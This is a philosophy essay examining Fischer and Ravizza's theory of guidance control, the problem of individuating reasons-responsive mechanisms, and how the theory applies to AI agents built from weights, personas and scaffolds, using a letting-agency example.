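# Which part of an AI system is the mechanism that acts? Reasons-responsiveness and the individuation of mechanisms in neural networks

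## What guidance control requires and what an AI agent is made of

In the philosophy of moral responsibility, guidance control is the control a person has over an act when it comes from the person's own way of deciding and that way of deciding is sensitive to reasons. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the idea in a 1998 book, and they hold that moral responsibility requires no more control than this. They call the way of deciding a "mechanism". In humans the mechanism is usually ordinary practical reasoning, but in an AI system several processes could count as the mechanism, and a judgment about responsibility can depend on which one is chosen.

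Most theorists accept at least two conditions on moral responsibility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* describes. The control condition fails when someone acts under force, and the epistemic condition fails when someone acts in innocent ignorance. Guidance control is a theory of the control condition. Responsibility also differs from blameworthiness. In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) define being responsible for an act as being a fit target, because of that act, for attitudes such as resentment or gratitude. A person can be responsible for a morally neutral act, or for a bad one without deserving blame, all things considered.

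### Jones and Black

*Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) uses a story to argue that a person can be responsible for an act he could not have avoided. For a long time nearly everyone had assumed the opposite, because they took the control that responsibility requires to be the power to do otherwise. Frankfurt named this assumption the principle of alternate possibilities.

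In Frankfurt's example, Black wants Jones to do a certain thing but prefers to keep his involvement hidden. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and will intervene only if he sees that Jones is going to decide against him. Black is an excellent judge of this. If he intervenes, he will use a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct tampering with Jones's brain, and Jones will do what Black wants. As it turns out, Jones decides for his own reasons to do exactly that thing, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black. Frankfurt's explanation is that Black's readiness to intervene played no role in leading Jones to act, and Jones would have done the same thing if Black had not been there.

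*Responsibility and Control* (Fischer, 1982) gives the version of the story that is easiest to reason about. Black is now a neurosurgeon who has put a device in Jones's brain, and a computer uses it to monitor Jones as he decides how to vote. If Jones inclines towards Carter, the computer will make him decide for Reagan. Jones decides for Reagan on his own, so the computer does not intervene. His responsibility seems to rest entirely on the actual course of events, in which he deliberates and votes, rather than on the alternative one, in which the computer takes over.

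Some critics object that Jones still has an alternative, since he could have begun to lean towards Carter. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, calls such alternatives "flickers of freedom" and thinks they are too slight to ground responsibility. If responsibility depends on an alternative, it should be one in which Jones himself chooses differently, but here the computer would make the choice. Other critics ask how Black can know what Jones will decide. If Jones's early inclination already settles his decision, the story assumes determinism, and a critic who thinks determinism excludes responsibility will not grant that Jones is responsible. If the inclination does not settle the decision, Jones can give the reassuring sign and then vote for Carter. This dispute is still open, but Fischer also points to other arguments for the same conclusion, including Daniel Dennett's.

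Fischer draws a distinction from it, which he illustrates with a car. A driver steers to the right, and the car goes right. Unknown to her, the steering is broken, and the car would have gone right whatever she did. She lacks *regulative control*, the power to make the car go another way. But she does guide it to the right, which she would not be doing if a sneeze had made her jerk the wheel. This is *guidance control*, and Fischer holds that responsibility requires only this kind of control. He also wants the account to hold whether the laws of nature fix every event or only make it 99% probable, because he thinks our status as responsible agents should not depend on which of these physicists find to be true.

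### From the agent to the mechanism

A natural way to distinguish a driver who steers from one who sneezes is that the first responds to reasons: given a good reason to turn left, she would have tried to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on compatibilism, the view that responsibility can exist in a deterministic world, uses a version of Frankfurt's story to show a problem with this proposal. Frank Zappa is playing the banjo, and if Jimi Hendrix walked in and asked him to play the guitar, he would gladly switch. Suppose, however, that a demon, Jerry Garcia, wants banjo music and will manipulate Frank if he shows any sign of stopping. With Jerry in the room, Frank would play the banjo even if Jimi asked him not to. As a whole person in his actual surroundings, Frank no longer responds to Jimi's request, yet he plays as freely as before because Jerry has not intervened.

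Fischer's solution is to test the process that actually led to the act instead of the agent. He leaves Jerry out, keeps the way Frank was deciding, and asks what would have happened if Jimi had come in. Frank would have picked up the guitar. So the process behind the banjo playing was responsive to reasons, although Frank in Jerry's presence was not. Cyr and Tognazzini, in *What Time Travel Teaches Us About Moral Responsibility*, count this separation of agent from mechanism among Fischer and Ravizza's key innovations. The separation lets Fischer and Ravizza keep Frankfurt's lesson and still talk about capacities, which always concern what would happen in other circumstances.

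Fischer uses "mechanism" to mean roughly "way" and does not want to posit an extra object inside the agent. Fischer and Ravizza say that different mechanisms, in this sense, are involved in a Frankfurt story. Ordinary practical reasoning operates in the actual course of events, while manipulation would operate in the alternative that never happens. They rely on the reader to see the difference and admit that they have no worked-out theory of how to distinguish one mechanism from another.

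### The definitions

Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out the theory as four nested definitions. Under the outermost definition, a person has guidance control over an act exactly when the act comes from a moderately reasons-responsive mechanism that is the person's own.

A mechanism is *moderately reasons-responsive* when it is regularly receptive to reasons, some of them moral, and at least weakly reactive to reasons, though not necessarily moral ones. Receptivity is the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity is the capacity to turn recognised reasons into choice and action.

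*Regular receptivity* has two clauses:

1. In some possible scenarios the agent has sufficient reason to act differently, the same kind of mechanism operates, and the agent recognises the reason.
2. Taken together, these scenarios form an understandable pattern.

Todd and Tognazzini explain the clauses with the example of someone who buys a $50 ticket to the Los Angeles Philharmonic. Suppose that if the price had been $5 million and she had been deciding in the same way, she would have seen that this was too much. That scenario satisfies the first clause. But suppose also that she would have seen no objection to a price of $6 million. The second clause excludes cases like hers, because someone who objects to $5 million but not to $6 million has a very odd grasp of prices and, unless there is a story that makes sense of it, is not responsible for buying the ticket.

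*Weak reactivity* asks for much less. There need be only one possible scenario in which all of the following hold:

1. The agent has sufficient reason to act differently.
2. The same kind of mechanism is at work.
3. The reason does not escape the agent.
4. Because of it, the agent makes a different choice and acts on that choice.

If the buyer would have put her purse away at $5 million because of the price, that is one such scenario, and her mechanism passes. Fischer and Ravizza justify this low bar by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason can react to any. This is among the least popular parts of their theory. Alfred Mele objected with the case of Fred, whose fear of open spaces has kept him at home for ten years and made him miss his daughter's wedding. Fred would have left the house if it had been on fire, and that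 one scenario is enough for him to pass. Fischer and Ravizza accept this result. They reply that Fred's urge to stay in is strong but resistible, so he is responsible for staying at home, though they would not be inclined to blame him. Fischer has since written that he could give up the "all of a piece" claim if necessary and keep the rest of the theory.

The looser wording in the definition of receptivity causes another problem. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who slaps a man to amuse a friend. Tony can see that anybody else's pain is a reason not to slap them, but he cannot see this man's pain as a reason at all. If Tony's pattern of recognition counts as understandable, the theory makes him responsible for ignoring a reason he could not recognise. If it does not count, he is not responsible for slapping anyone else either, even when he sees why he should not. Of the repairs they consider,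 the one that addresses the root of the problem adds a requirement that the agent be able to recognise the reason that was actually there. This addition seems sensible, and worth keeping in mind for systems whose blind spots may not resemble human ones.

The definitions of receptivity and reactivity both contain the phrase "same kind of mechanism", and the other two definitions depend on it because they are built from these. The theory needs this phrase. Suppose that the ticket buyer would never have noticed a price of $5 million, but her bank would have blocked the payment. She would have ended up without a ticket, but the bank's fraud check is not part of how she decides, so she deserves no credit for it. To learn about the process that led to the purchase, we have to hold that process fixed while changing the reasons. We therefore need to know what belongs to the process, which is obvious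 in the case of the buyer and her bank.

Guidance control also requires ownership, because a surgeon or hypnotist could in principle install a mechanism that responds well to reasons but is not the agent's own. On Fischer's account, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for acting from it, which means forming certain beliefs about themselves as agents and about the effects of their actions.

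### The letting-agency case

Suppose a letting agency tells an AI agent to send final demands to tenants who are more than 60 days in arrears. One of these tenants, according to her file, is in intensive care and has an agreed payment plan. The agent sends her the demand.

We assume that the two facts in the file give sufficient reason not to send the letter, but they are different kinds of reason. Any competent clerk, whatever their morals, would hold the letter back because of the payment plan. The tenant's being in intensive care is a moral reason if anything is, and Fischer and Ravizza require receptivity to some moral reasons. A process that could recognize payment plans and clerical errors but never a person's distress would fail their test, however reliable it was.

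We apply the test by changing the file. Suppose it had recorded that the tenant had died, that she had paid in full the day before, or that the debt belonged to another tenant with the same surname. If the agent would have recognised the reason in a sensible range of such scenarios, the process behind the demand is regularly receptive. If it would also have held the letter back for that reason in at least one of them, the process is weakly reactive. But an agent could still have Tony's problem. It might pass the test on all these variations and yet be unable to register intensive care as a reason. The original definitions would then count its mechanism as responsive, although on Todd and Tognazzini's view the agent should not be held responsible for this letter.

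Frankfurt, Fischer and Ravizza built their cases around human beings, and applying them to an AI system presupposes that the system can register reasons. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, argue that nothing in the control condition rules this out in principle. A system does not need a special detector for morally relevant facts, any more than people need one for apples, which they recognise by colour and shape. People see that a swimmer is in trouble by seeing her wave and hearing her shout, and a machine can pick up the same signs. The harder requirement, in their view, is that a responsible agent must be aware of an act as its own, and whether an AI system can have that awareness depends on a theory of first-person thought that nobody yet has. Flexibility alone does not make a system responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of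 Philosophy gives the example of a program that plays Space Invaders and adjusts its moves to its circumstances, but that it would be absurd to praise for saving the Earth. The entry suggests that such a program may lack, among other things, access to moral reasons, and without that access it would also fail Fischer and Ravizza's test. Even if the letting agent does better, we still have to decide what to hold fixed when the file changes.

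### The parts of an AI agent

An agent like this one typically runs on a large language model, a neural network that reads and produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word.

The *weights* are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the network turns inputs into outputs. Many users' conversations can run on the same weights at once.

A *forward pass* is one run of the network, from the text so far to a probability for each possible next token.

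*Sampling* is the procedure that picks one token from those probabilities. The chosen token is added to the text, and the next forward pass takes the extended text as input.

The *conversation* is the text the model takes as input on one occasion, including its own earlier output. A *virtual instance* is the model as it runs on one conversation, whatever hardware it runs on.

A *persona* is a stable, recognisable profile of dispositions that the model adopts. The helpful assistant is the familiar one.

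The *scaffold* is the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and repeated turns. In the letting agency, the scaffold would fetch the tenant's file and pass the finished letter to the mail system.

Each of these contributed to the demand, but on very different scales. A single forward pass produces one token of a letter that may need a few hundred. The weights existed before the agency had any tenants in arrears, and thousands of other businesses may be using them at the same time. A human decision has parts too, but nobody is tempted to ask whether Jones's vote came from his neurons or from everything he did that day.

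### Who the agent is and which process produced the act

The question of who sent the demand is easy to confuse with the question of which process produced it. Philosophers who work on individuating AI minds, that is, on what counts as one mind rather than two, address the first question. They ask, for instance, whether a user who talks to an AI system is dealing with the model, one running instance of it, or a persona.

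Identifying the agent does not settle which mechanism is operating. In Frankfurt's story, Jones votes for Reagan whether or not the computer steps in, so the agent is the same in both cases but the mechanism is different. Identifying the mechanism does not settle who the agent is either, since two different people can both act from ordinary practical reasoning. Fischer and Ravizza's definitions need both notions, because in every scenario a mechanism *operates* and an agent *recognises* the reason.

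Yishai Cohen has proposed that only an agent's intrinsic properties bear on whether its mechanism is reasons-responsive. Cyr and Tognazzini find his argument for this principle weak but grant that it has "the ring of truth". Events across town, for example, do not seem to affect anyone's capacity to decide. With human beings, the principle would let us look for the mechanism inside the agent and ignore the rest. We cannot apply it to the letting agent until we have said where that agent stops. The memory and the mail tool are inside it if the agent is the whole scaffolded system, and outside it if the agent is the model.

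Even if we settled where the agent's boundary lies, we would still have to identify the mechanism that acted. Suppose someone concludes, on good grounds, that the agent in the letting agency is the persona. They would still need to show that the persona is also the process that led to the demand, and then explain how much the instructions, the file or the weights could change while the kind of process stayed the same.

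## Why the mechanism is hard to pick out in human action

In the case of the ticket buyer and her bank, it was easy to say what belongs to the process we hold fixed. It is harder with phobias, addictions and surgically implanted desires, because we can reasonably describe the process in several ways, and a person can pass the test under one description and fail it under another.

### The argument

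The difficulty comes from four premises:

1. Responsiveness to reasons is a property of kinds of mechanism.
2. The process behind any act belongs to many kinds at once.
3. Some of those kinds may be responsive while others are not.
4. Fischer and Ravizza give no rule for choosing between them.

If all four are true, the theory does not determine whether a person had guidance control over an act when different kinds give different results for it. This would not make the theory false, and it would not matter in the many cases where every plausible kind gives the same result.

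The first premise comes from the definitions, which Todd and Tognazzini state for a "kind of mechanism". If Fischer and Ravizza dropped the kinds and spoke only of the particular process that went on in one person's head on one afternoon, they would still need to say how different that process could have been while remaining the same process. It happened only once, with the reasons that were there, so to find out whether it would have responded to other reasons, we have to imagine it going differently.

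Determinism gives Fischer and Ravizza another reason to speak of kinds of mechanism. If determinism is true, the same mechanism, given the same reasons in exactly the same circumstances, always produces the same result. So the evidence that someone could have reacted to a reason she ignored has to come from scenarios in which she has other reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* calls this ironic, since the reason she ignored is the one we blame her for ignoring. Those scenarios are relevant to what she actually did only because the same kind of mechanism operates in them.

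A man who stays at home because he is afraid of open spaces illustrates the second premise. He is deliberating, deliberating in fear, deliberating in fear of open spaces, and deliberating in fear of open spaces in a house that is not on fire. All of these descriptions are true of the same process. We can discard the last one, because the state of the house is not part of how he decides. But his fear, its strength and its place among his other fears are all part of how he decides, so many descriptions remain.

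For the third premise, we can work out from the definitions how the result changes with the description. Weak reactivity requires only one suitable scenario, and if a narrow kind of mechanism operates in that scenario, so does any broader kind that includes it. So a mechanism that is weakly reactive under a narrow description is also weakly reactive under a broader one, but the reverse does not hold. Regular receptivity is less predictable, because adding scenarios can either complete an understandable pattern or spoil it.

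### Kinds that are too narrow and kinds that are too broad

In a 2001 review discussed in *Remixed Responsibility* (Taylor 2016), Michael McKenna argued that if we define a mechanism as a very narrow kind, by its fine neural properties, it is implausible that we could ever hold it fixed. Suppose the ticket buyer's mechanism is the exact pattern of activity in her brain as she pays $50. For her to notice that the price is $5 million, some of her neurons would have to fire differently, so by this definition a different mechanism would be operating. The same mechanism could never operate in a scenario where she recognises a new reason. She and everyone else would therefore fail the test for receptivity, whatever they did.

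We could avoid this problem by defining the mechanism by the brain's lasting connections instead of its momentary activity, since the connections could stay the same while the price changed. But a person has much the same connections whether she is deliberating calmly, panicking or dreaming, so this definition is already broad.

Taylor instead argues that there is no point in looking for the mechanism among the neurons, because responsiveness to reasons is a large-scale property and nobody has a coherent way of saying in physical terms what a reason is. This seems right about neurons, but a psychological description can also be too specific. If the mechanism is "deciding while believing that the ticket costs $50", it cannot operate in someone who believes that the ticket costs $5 million. We need a psychological description that leaves out the particular reasons, and we still don't know how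 much else to leave out.

Very broad kinds have the opposite fault. The broadest one that could be of any use is "whatever goes on in the brain and leads to an act". This kind operates when the computer in Frankfurt's story takes over and makes Jones vote for Reagan. It also operates when Jones deliberates undisturbed, and then he would change his vote if he had a good enough reason. The manipulated Jones therefore counts as weakly reactive, and his reactivity no longer distinguishes him from the Jones who decides for himself, although the theory was meant to separate the two.

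The same broad kind of mechanism can also make ordinary people count as unresponsive to reasons. It operates when Jones is drugged, half asleep or under hypnosis, and in those states he would miss reasons that he would otherwise see at once. Across all the scenarios, whether he recognises a reason may have little to do with how good it is. We could explain the pattern by pointing out that he was half asleep in some of them, but then we would be sorting the scenarios by a narrower kind of mechanism.

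The mechanism must therefore lie between these extremes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies it with those features of the agent that played the causal role in bringing about the act. This rules out Black's device and the demon in the recording studio, since neither did anything, but it leaves open how to describe the features that did play a role. If a man's fear kept him indoors, we could still call the mechanism fear, fear of open spaces, or a fear of open spaces that only a greater fear could overcome.

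### The natural mechanism

Fischer and Ravizza deal with this by assuming, in a passage Taylor quotes from their 1998 book, that each act has an "intuitively natural mechanism" that is the right one for judging guidance control and responsibility. This is plausible for most acts. If asked how Jones came to vote for Reagan, almost anyone would say that he thought about it and made up his mind, rather than mention his neurons or the weather.

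Two years later the philosopher Michael Bratman asked Fischer and Ravizza how they individuate mechanisms. They called it "a difficult but fair question" and admitted that they had no worked-out theory. They defended their approach, which was to sort mechanisms in ways that seemed natural and to try to do so consistently throughout the book. They asked readers to check whether they had succeeded, and to judge the theory as a whole by how well it handles difficult puzzles about responsibility.

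We can reasonably sort mechanisms into kinds without defining the kinds, because a distinction can be real even if nobody can define it. People distinguished murder from manslaughter long before anyone had a satisfactory theory of intention. But the defence has limits. Natural groupings help only where people agree on what is natural, which is mostly in the easy cases. Consistency is a constraint, but two people could each sort mechanisms consistently and still sort them differently. Success with hard cases supports the theory only if we sorted the mechanisms first, rather than choosing the kind in each case to get the verdict we wanted.

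The defence looks strongest when read with the method in Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*. Fischer looks for natural principles that fit the clear cases, accepts that they may give jarring results in others, and adjusts principles and judgments to each other until they fit as well as they can. On this reading, we learn the kinds of mechanism from clear cases such as Jones and apply them to unclear ones, changing them only when we have a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, concludes that a theory that relies only on examples and intuitions about them has "no principled basis for mechanism individuation". The cases of Fred and the addict help show which assessment is fairer.

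### Fred, Brown and the addict

In Mele's example, Fred is afraid of going outside but even more afraid of raging fires. Mele imagines a fire breaking out on the day of the wedding, so that Fred leaves the house and goes to the wedding. Fischer and Ravizza count this as a case of Fred's actual mechanism reacting to a reason.

They are right only if the same kind of mechanism operates during the fire. If the kind is "deliberation by someone with a severe fear of open spaces", it does operate then, and Fred passes. If the kind is "deliberation in which fear of open spaces outweighs everything else", it does not, because his fear of the fire is stronger, and we learn nothing from the fire about the mechanism that kept him at home. We would then need some lesser reason that would have got him out of the house, and Mele's story does not suggest one. Fred's family had spent years trying to persuade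 him and offering him incentives, without success.

In another case Fischer and Ravizza take the narrower view. Their 1998 book has an example about Brown and a very pleasant drug called Plezu. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Brown as addicted to it, while Taylor describes the drug as non-addictive. Suppose that Brown would turn Plezu down only when a strong reason gave him "considerably more energy or focus" than he usually has. There are two ways to describe this:

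- His ordinary mechanism can react to strong reasons but not to weaker ones.
- His ordinary mechanism cannot react to these reasons at all, and a strong reason brings a different mechanism into operation.

Fischer and Ravizza choose the second description. They have to avoid the first because they claim that reactivity is "all of a piece". If one mechanism could react to strong reasons but not to weak ones, its reacting in one scenario would not show that it could have reacted to the reason the person actually had. Weak reactivity would no longer be enough, and they acknowledge that this would make it harder to reconcile their account of responsiveness with compatibilism. McKenna objected that nothing in the example itself favours their description over the first, and it is hard to disagree with him. They seem to have chosen it to protect another part of their theory.

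Fischer and Ravizza invited readers to check their consistency, and one way to do so is to compare Fred with Brown. A burning house presumably gives Fred more energy and focus than he has on an ordinary morning. If extra energy means a new mechanism for Brown, it should mean one for Fred too, and then the fire is no evidence that Fred could have gone to the wedding. They could answer that Fred was always able to resist his urge to stay indoors, and that he needed a better reason but no extra energy. That may be right, but it requires us to know already whether he could have resisted, which is what imagining the fire was supposed to establish.

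The same problem is sharper for an addict who would refuse the next dose only if it were going to kill him. Suppose he is not to blame for his addiction, so we cannot trace his responsibility back to earlier choices, as Fischer and Ravizza do with addicts who are to blame. Tonight he takes a dose although he will lose his job for it. If the same mechanism would operate when the dose was fatal, that mechanism is weakly reactive. Fischer and Ravizza hold that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any such reason, so he could also have refused for the sake of his job, and he has the reactivity that responsibility requires. If the fear of death would bring in a new mechanism, there may be no scenario in which his actual mechanism reacts. His urge then seems irresistible, and Fischer and Ravizza agree that people are not responsible for acting on irresistible urges.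 Whether he has the required reactivity therefore depends on how we count mechanisms, even though the facts about him are the same either way.

It seems more natural to say that he has one mechanism, which reacts only to very strong reasons. Many people can respond to a large threat but not to a small one, and we do not usually think of them as switching between two ways of deciding. But if we say this, we have to give up the idea that one reaction proves a general capacity.

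By 2006 Fischer was willing to move some way in this direction. He considers a stricter condition, suggested by Mele, with "spheres of responsiveness". Under this condition, a reaction in one of the outer spheres, to something as extreme as a fire, need not show enough responsiveness for responsibility. He admits that the borders of the spheres may be hard to draw, but thinks he could keep the "all of a piece" claim, because someone who can react to any reason may still find it very difficult in a particular context. The proposal is an improvement even with vague borders, because we can at least compare how strong a reason must be to move different people, whereas it was unclear in either case whether a new mechanism had begun to operate.

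### Judith and Mary

Bratman was asking about Judith, whose case raises the problem for ownership rather than responsiveness. Judith has always been peaceful and abhorred violence. Without her knowledge, scientists implant in her a strong but resistible desire to be violent, and she attacks a friend, unprovoked, when they meet for coffee. Her mechanism is weakly reactive, since she would have held back if that had been the only way to save the earth from nuclear annihilation. Fischer and Ravizza say she is still not responsible, because the mechanism is not her own.

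People take responsibility for kinds of mechanism, not for each act separately, so it matters again which kind produced Judith's attack. She presumably took responsibility for her ordinary practical reasoning long ago. If the attack came from that reasoning with an unusual desire added, she already owned the mechanism and the theory makes her responsible. To avoid this, Fischer and Ravizza need the surgery to have given her a different kind of mechanism. Bratman pointed out that neither "the actual motivational workings of the desire" nor the history of its implantation will do as a description of that mechanism. An implanted desire may work in the same way as one that a person grew up with. The implantation is over by the time Judith acts, and she knows nothing about it. Few of us know where our desires came from, so if owning a mechanism required that knowledge, few of us would own any.

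Fischer and Ravizza reply that their way of sorting mechanisms doesn't require an agent to know everything about a mechanism's inner workings or where its inputs came from. They find it "tolerably clear" that ordinary practical reasoning differs in kind from reasoning in which someone has implanted crucial inputs by direct manipulation, and they say the same intuition underlies their treatment of the Frankfurt cases. But those cases support them less than they suggest. When Black's computer takes over, it overrides Jones's deliberation and so changes what happens in his head. Judith still deliberates as she always has, except that she has a new and very strong desire. So even if Black's intervention is a different kind of mechanism, Judith's reasoning may not be.

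Bratman would call Judith's attack "culpable irresponsibility", which Fischer and Ravizza find too harsh. He also imagined a surgeon who implants a whole structure of preferences that responds well to reasons, and suggested that the surgeon might have created a responsible agent. Fischer and Ravizza answer with the case of Mary, who has always strongly supported a woman's right to choose abortion but strongly opposes it after secret surgery. Her new preferences respond to reasons, because she would support abortion if she came to recognise a good reason to. Fischer and Ravizza still think she is not responsible, since the preferences are not yet hers. She could become responsible, perhaps soon after the surgery, by taking responsibility for the new mechanism, which might mean finding out about the operation and accepting its results.

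Mary is a more persuasive example than Judith, because it is easier to feel that somebody has replaced her. But her case does not help us individuate mechanisms. We could say that she has a new mechanism, or that she has her old mechanism with new contents and the way the contents arrived excuses her. Fischer and Ravizza prefer the first explanation, but her case does not rule out the second.

The cases of Fred and Judith show how much the theory depends on history. Each acts on a strong urge but would resist it for a sufficiently drastic reason (a fire for Fred, nuclear war for Judith). Fischer and Ravizza hold Fred responsible and Judith not, because his phobia can be assumed to have developed in a way that makes the mechanism his. They concede that this is a "subtle discrimination". It also implies that two processes that respond to reasons in much the same way can belong to different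 kinds because of how they began. Testing responsiveness, though, only required asking how the process works now. The theory seems to need one way of sorting mechanisms for responsiveness and another for ownership, though it describes both as sameness of kind.

Fischer's own judgments about manipulated people have varied. Derk Pereboom, who thinks that determinism excludes responsibility, devised a series of cases. In the first, manipulators produce a person's every decision by stimulating his brain, and in the second, they programmed him long before the act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fischer granted in 2006 that the people in both cases are responsible, though not blameworthy. *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* attributes a different view to him, that someone designed by others at the start of life can be responsible, but someone under direct and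 immediate manipulation is not, because he does not own the mechanism. Fischer's verdicts would probably be steadier if the natural way of sorting mechanisms were obvious in these cases.

### Tony's blind spot

The problem arises again for receptivity in the case of Tony, who cannot see one man's pain as a reason not to slap him. Todd and Tognazzini argued that the theory misjudges some of Tony's slaps whether or not his pattern of recognizing reasons counts as understandable.

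McKenna notes in a 2005 paper that Fischer and Ravizza proposed a test for whether a person's pattern of responses is understandable. We imagine a sane and reasonable outsider interviewing the person, and ask whether the pattern makes sense and fits reality. The woman who minds paying $5 million but not $6 million would fail this test. With Tony, the interviewer would find that he understands perfectly well why one should not hurt people but has a single inexplicable gap, and it is unclear what the interviewer should conclude. A single conclusion about Tony's whole pattern would not help anyway, because we want different verdicts for different slaps.

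The dilemma assumes that the same kind of mechanism operates whomever Tony is facing. We could escape it by saying that "deliberation about this man" is one kind and "deliberation about other people" is another. The first never recognises pain as a reason, so Tony is not responsible for slapping the man, but the second does, so he is responsible when he slaps Jessica. Both verdicts are right, but we have reached them by defining the first kind of mechanism by the very failure that we wanted to excuse. Anyone could excuse a failure this way. A cheat who overlooked his partner's interests could say that he acted from "deliberation in which my partner's interests do not come to mind", which is never receptive to them.

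Todd and Tognazzini focus on receptivity instead of the mechanism. They first consider whether receptivity is all of a piece, as reactivity is supposed to be, so that anyone who can recognise one reason can recognise every reason. This is implausible, since people do have local blind spots. A weaker version applies only within a type of reason. If a friend sees that breaking a promise to Jim was wrong, we would not believe him when he says that he cannot see the same thing about a promise to Jill. They find this version appealing, but the problem recurs between types, because we can imagine a Tony who is blind to pain of every sort and receptive to every other type of reason. The weaker version also requires us to say which reasons belong to the same type, such as whether one man's pain is the same type of reason as a stranger's or a dog's, and types of reason are no easier to individuate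 than kinds of mechanism.

The best repair requires that the person be able to recognise the reason that was actually there, but it too relies on the idea of a mechanism. When Todd and Tognazzini say that Tony cannot recognise the man's pain as a reason, they mean that he does not recognise it as one in any possible scenario where his actual kind of mechanism operates. If that kind were broad enough to include the mechanism Tony would have after long and successful therapy, there would be a scenario in which he does recognise it, and he would count as able to do so.

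### The generality problem in epistemology

Epistemologists have argued for decades about a similar problem. Reliabilism holds that a belief is justified when the process that produced it is reliable, which roughly means that it tends to produce true beliefs. But every process belongs to many types. *The generality problem for reliabilism* (PhilPapers) gives the example of someone whose belief that she is looking at a computer comes from visual perception, from visual perception under favourable conditions, and from visual perception under favourable conditions at this particular place and time. These types may differ in reliability, so the reliabilist has to say which of them determines whether the belief is justified.

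Conee and Feldman (1998) argue that a solution to the generality problem must be principled, classify beliefs plausibly, and stay true to the spirit of reliabilism. Choosing a type for each belief to match our intuitions is not principled, because anyone can do that. Mechanisms must be sorted in a principled way too, and Fischer and Ravizza's handling of Brown looks very much like a choice made to match intuitions. Their general method is better, since they try to sort mechanisms consistently, but consistent sorting is not yet a principle that someone else could apply to a new case.

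The analogy is less exact at the extremes. On the definition that Conee and Feldman borrow from William Alston, a process type is reliable if it would yield a high proportion of truths over a wide range of typical situations. If we narrow the type until it covers a single true belief, its record is perfect, so every true belief comes out justified. If we narrow a mechanism until it operates only with the reasons that were actually present, it responds to nothing, so everybody is excused. Broadening a type can raise or lower its proportion of truths, but a mechanism that is weakly reactive remains so however much we broaden it. In a dispute about reactivity, a broad description therefore always favours a person's accusers, and a narrow one favours the defence.

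Another difference from reliabilism favours Fischer and Ravizza. A reliabilist needs the right type of process for every belief. The Frankfurt cases, which led them to mechanisms, require only that deliberating and having a computer override one's deliberation be different kinds of process, and hardly anyone denies this. The problem arises only when Fischer and Ravizza apply the same notion to phobias, blind spots and implanted desires.

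Defenders of reliabilism often reply that other theories have the same problem. *Reliabilism and the Generality Problem* argues that almost every competing theory in epistemology needs a theory of relevant types as much as reliabilism does. Berker (2007), in *The Particular and the General*, finds an exactly parallel problem in Kantian ethics about how specific or general an agent's maxim, the principle behind an act, should be. If so many theories have the problem, it is a poor reason to abandon one for another, but it is still a reason to distrust any verdict that depends on an unexplained choice of kind.

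*Reliabilism and the Generality Problem* also argues that we cannot find the relevant type from the causal features of a process alone, and that we have to consider what would have happened in other possible circumstances. If the same is true of action, Fischer and Ravizza's account risks being circular. We would need to know what the process would have done in other circumstances to identify the mechanism, but we are supposed to learn this from the test for responsiveness, which we apply after identifying the mechanism. They could avoid the circle by using some of these facts to sort mechanisms and others to test them. For Fred, that would mean deciding whether his behaviour in a fire helps to define his mechanism or is evidence about how it responds.

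## Proposals for fixing the mechanism or doing without it

A rule for sorting mechanisms would remove the risk of circularity if we could apply it before knowing how a person would respond to other reasons. Philosophers have suggested several rules, but some think the search is a mistake and either attribute responsiveness to the whole agent or look only at what actually caused the act.

### Rules for sorting mechanisms

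In a note to his 2005 paper, McKenna mentions a rule he was still working on for deciding when two acts come from the same mechanism. It would depend on how morally competent people interpret conduct, particularly what they take an act to show about the quality of someone's will. In Judith's case, a friend who knew about the surgery would probably not take the attack to show what Judith thinks of her, so the attack would count as coming from a different mechanism. That is the answer Fischer and Ravizza wanted, and we reach it without examining how the implanted desire works.

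Quality of will is also what we blame people for, so the interpreters may be deciding whether Judith is to blame and then sorting her mechanisms to match. McKenna could reply that interpretation comes before blame, since we can usually tell that a remark was a joke before we decide whether it was cruel. This seems right for human beings, who have long practice at interpreting each other. The reply helps less with a letter written by software, because competent people disagree about whether such a letter shows any attitude at all.

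In *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* (2012), James Steadman gives a common-sense account of the kinds of mechanism that matter for responsibility. He also argues that responsibility takes much more control than Fischer and Ravizza require, a level he calls "regular reasons-responsiveness". This stricter standard may help more than the account of mechanisms. If it requires a mechanism to react to a whole range of reasons, then the mechanism of an addict who would refuse only a fatal dose is not reactive enough, whether or not the fear of death would bring in a new one. Describing a mechanism broadly would also no longer automatically favour a person's accusers, because a single reaction in a remote scenario would not be enough to show that the mechanism is suitably reactive.

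Common sense is a weaker basis for sorting mechanisms. It distinguishes deliberation from habit and panic, but Fischer and Ravizza already relied on what seems natural, and that gave no clear answer about Brown or Judith. Steadman could answer that fewer verdicts depend on how mechanisms are sorted once the standard is higher. Even so, common sense has no established way of sorting the processes inside a neural network.

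Philosophers of science have a more exact test, which they developed to identify the parts of the brain that belong to the mechanism behind an ability. Carl Craver proposed it in 2007 as "mutual manipulability". As *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* states it, a part belongs to the mechanism if we can change what the whole does by intervening on the part, and change what the part does by intervening on the whole. For example, silencing certain brain cells makes a mouse worse at finding its way through a maze, and putting the mouse in a maze makes those cells more active. The test is attractive for AI because engineers can intervene on software much more easily than neuroscientists can on a brain. They could delete the letting agent's memory and see whether the letter changes, then give the agent another task and see whether it uses its memory differently.

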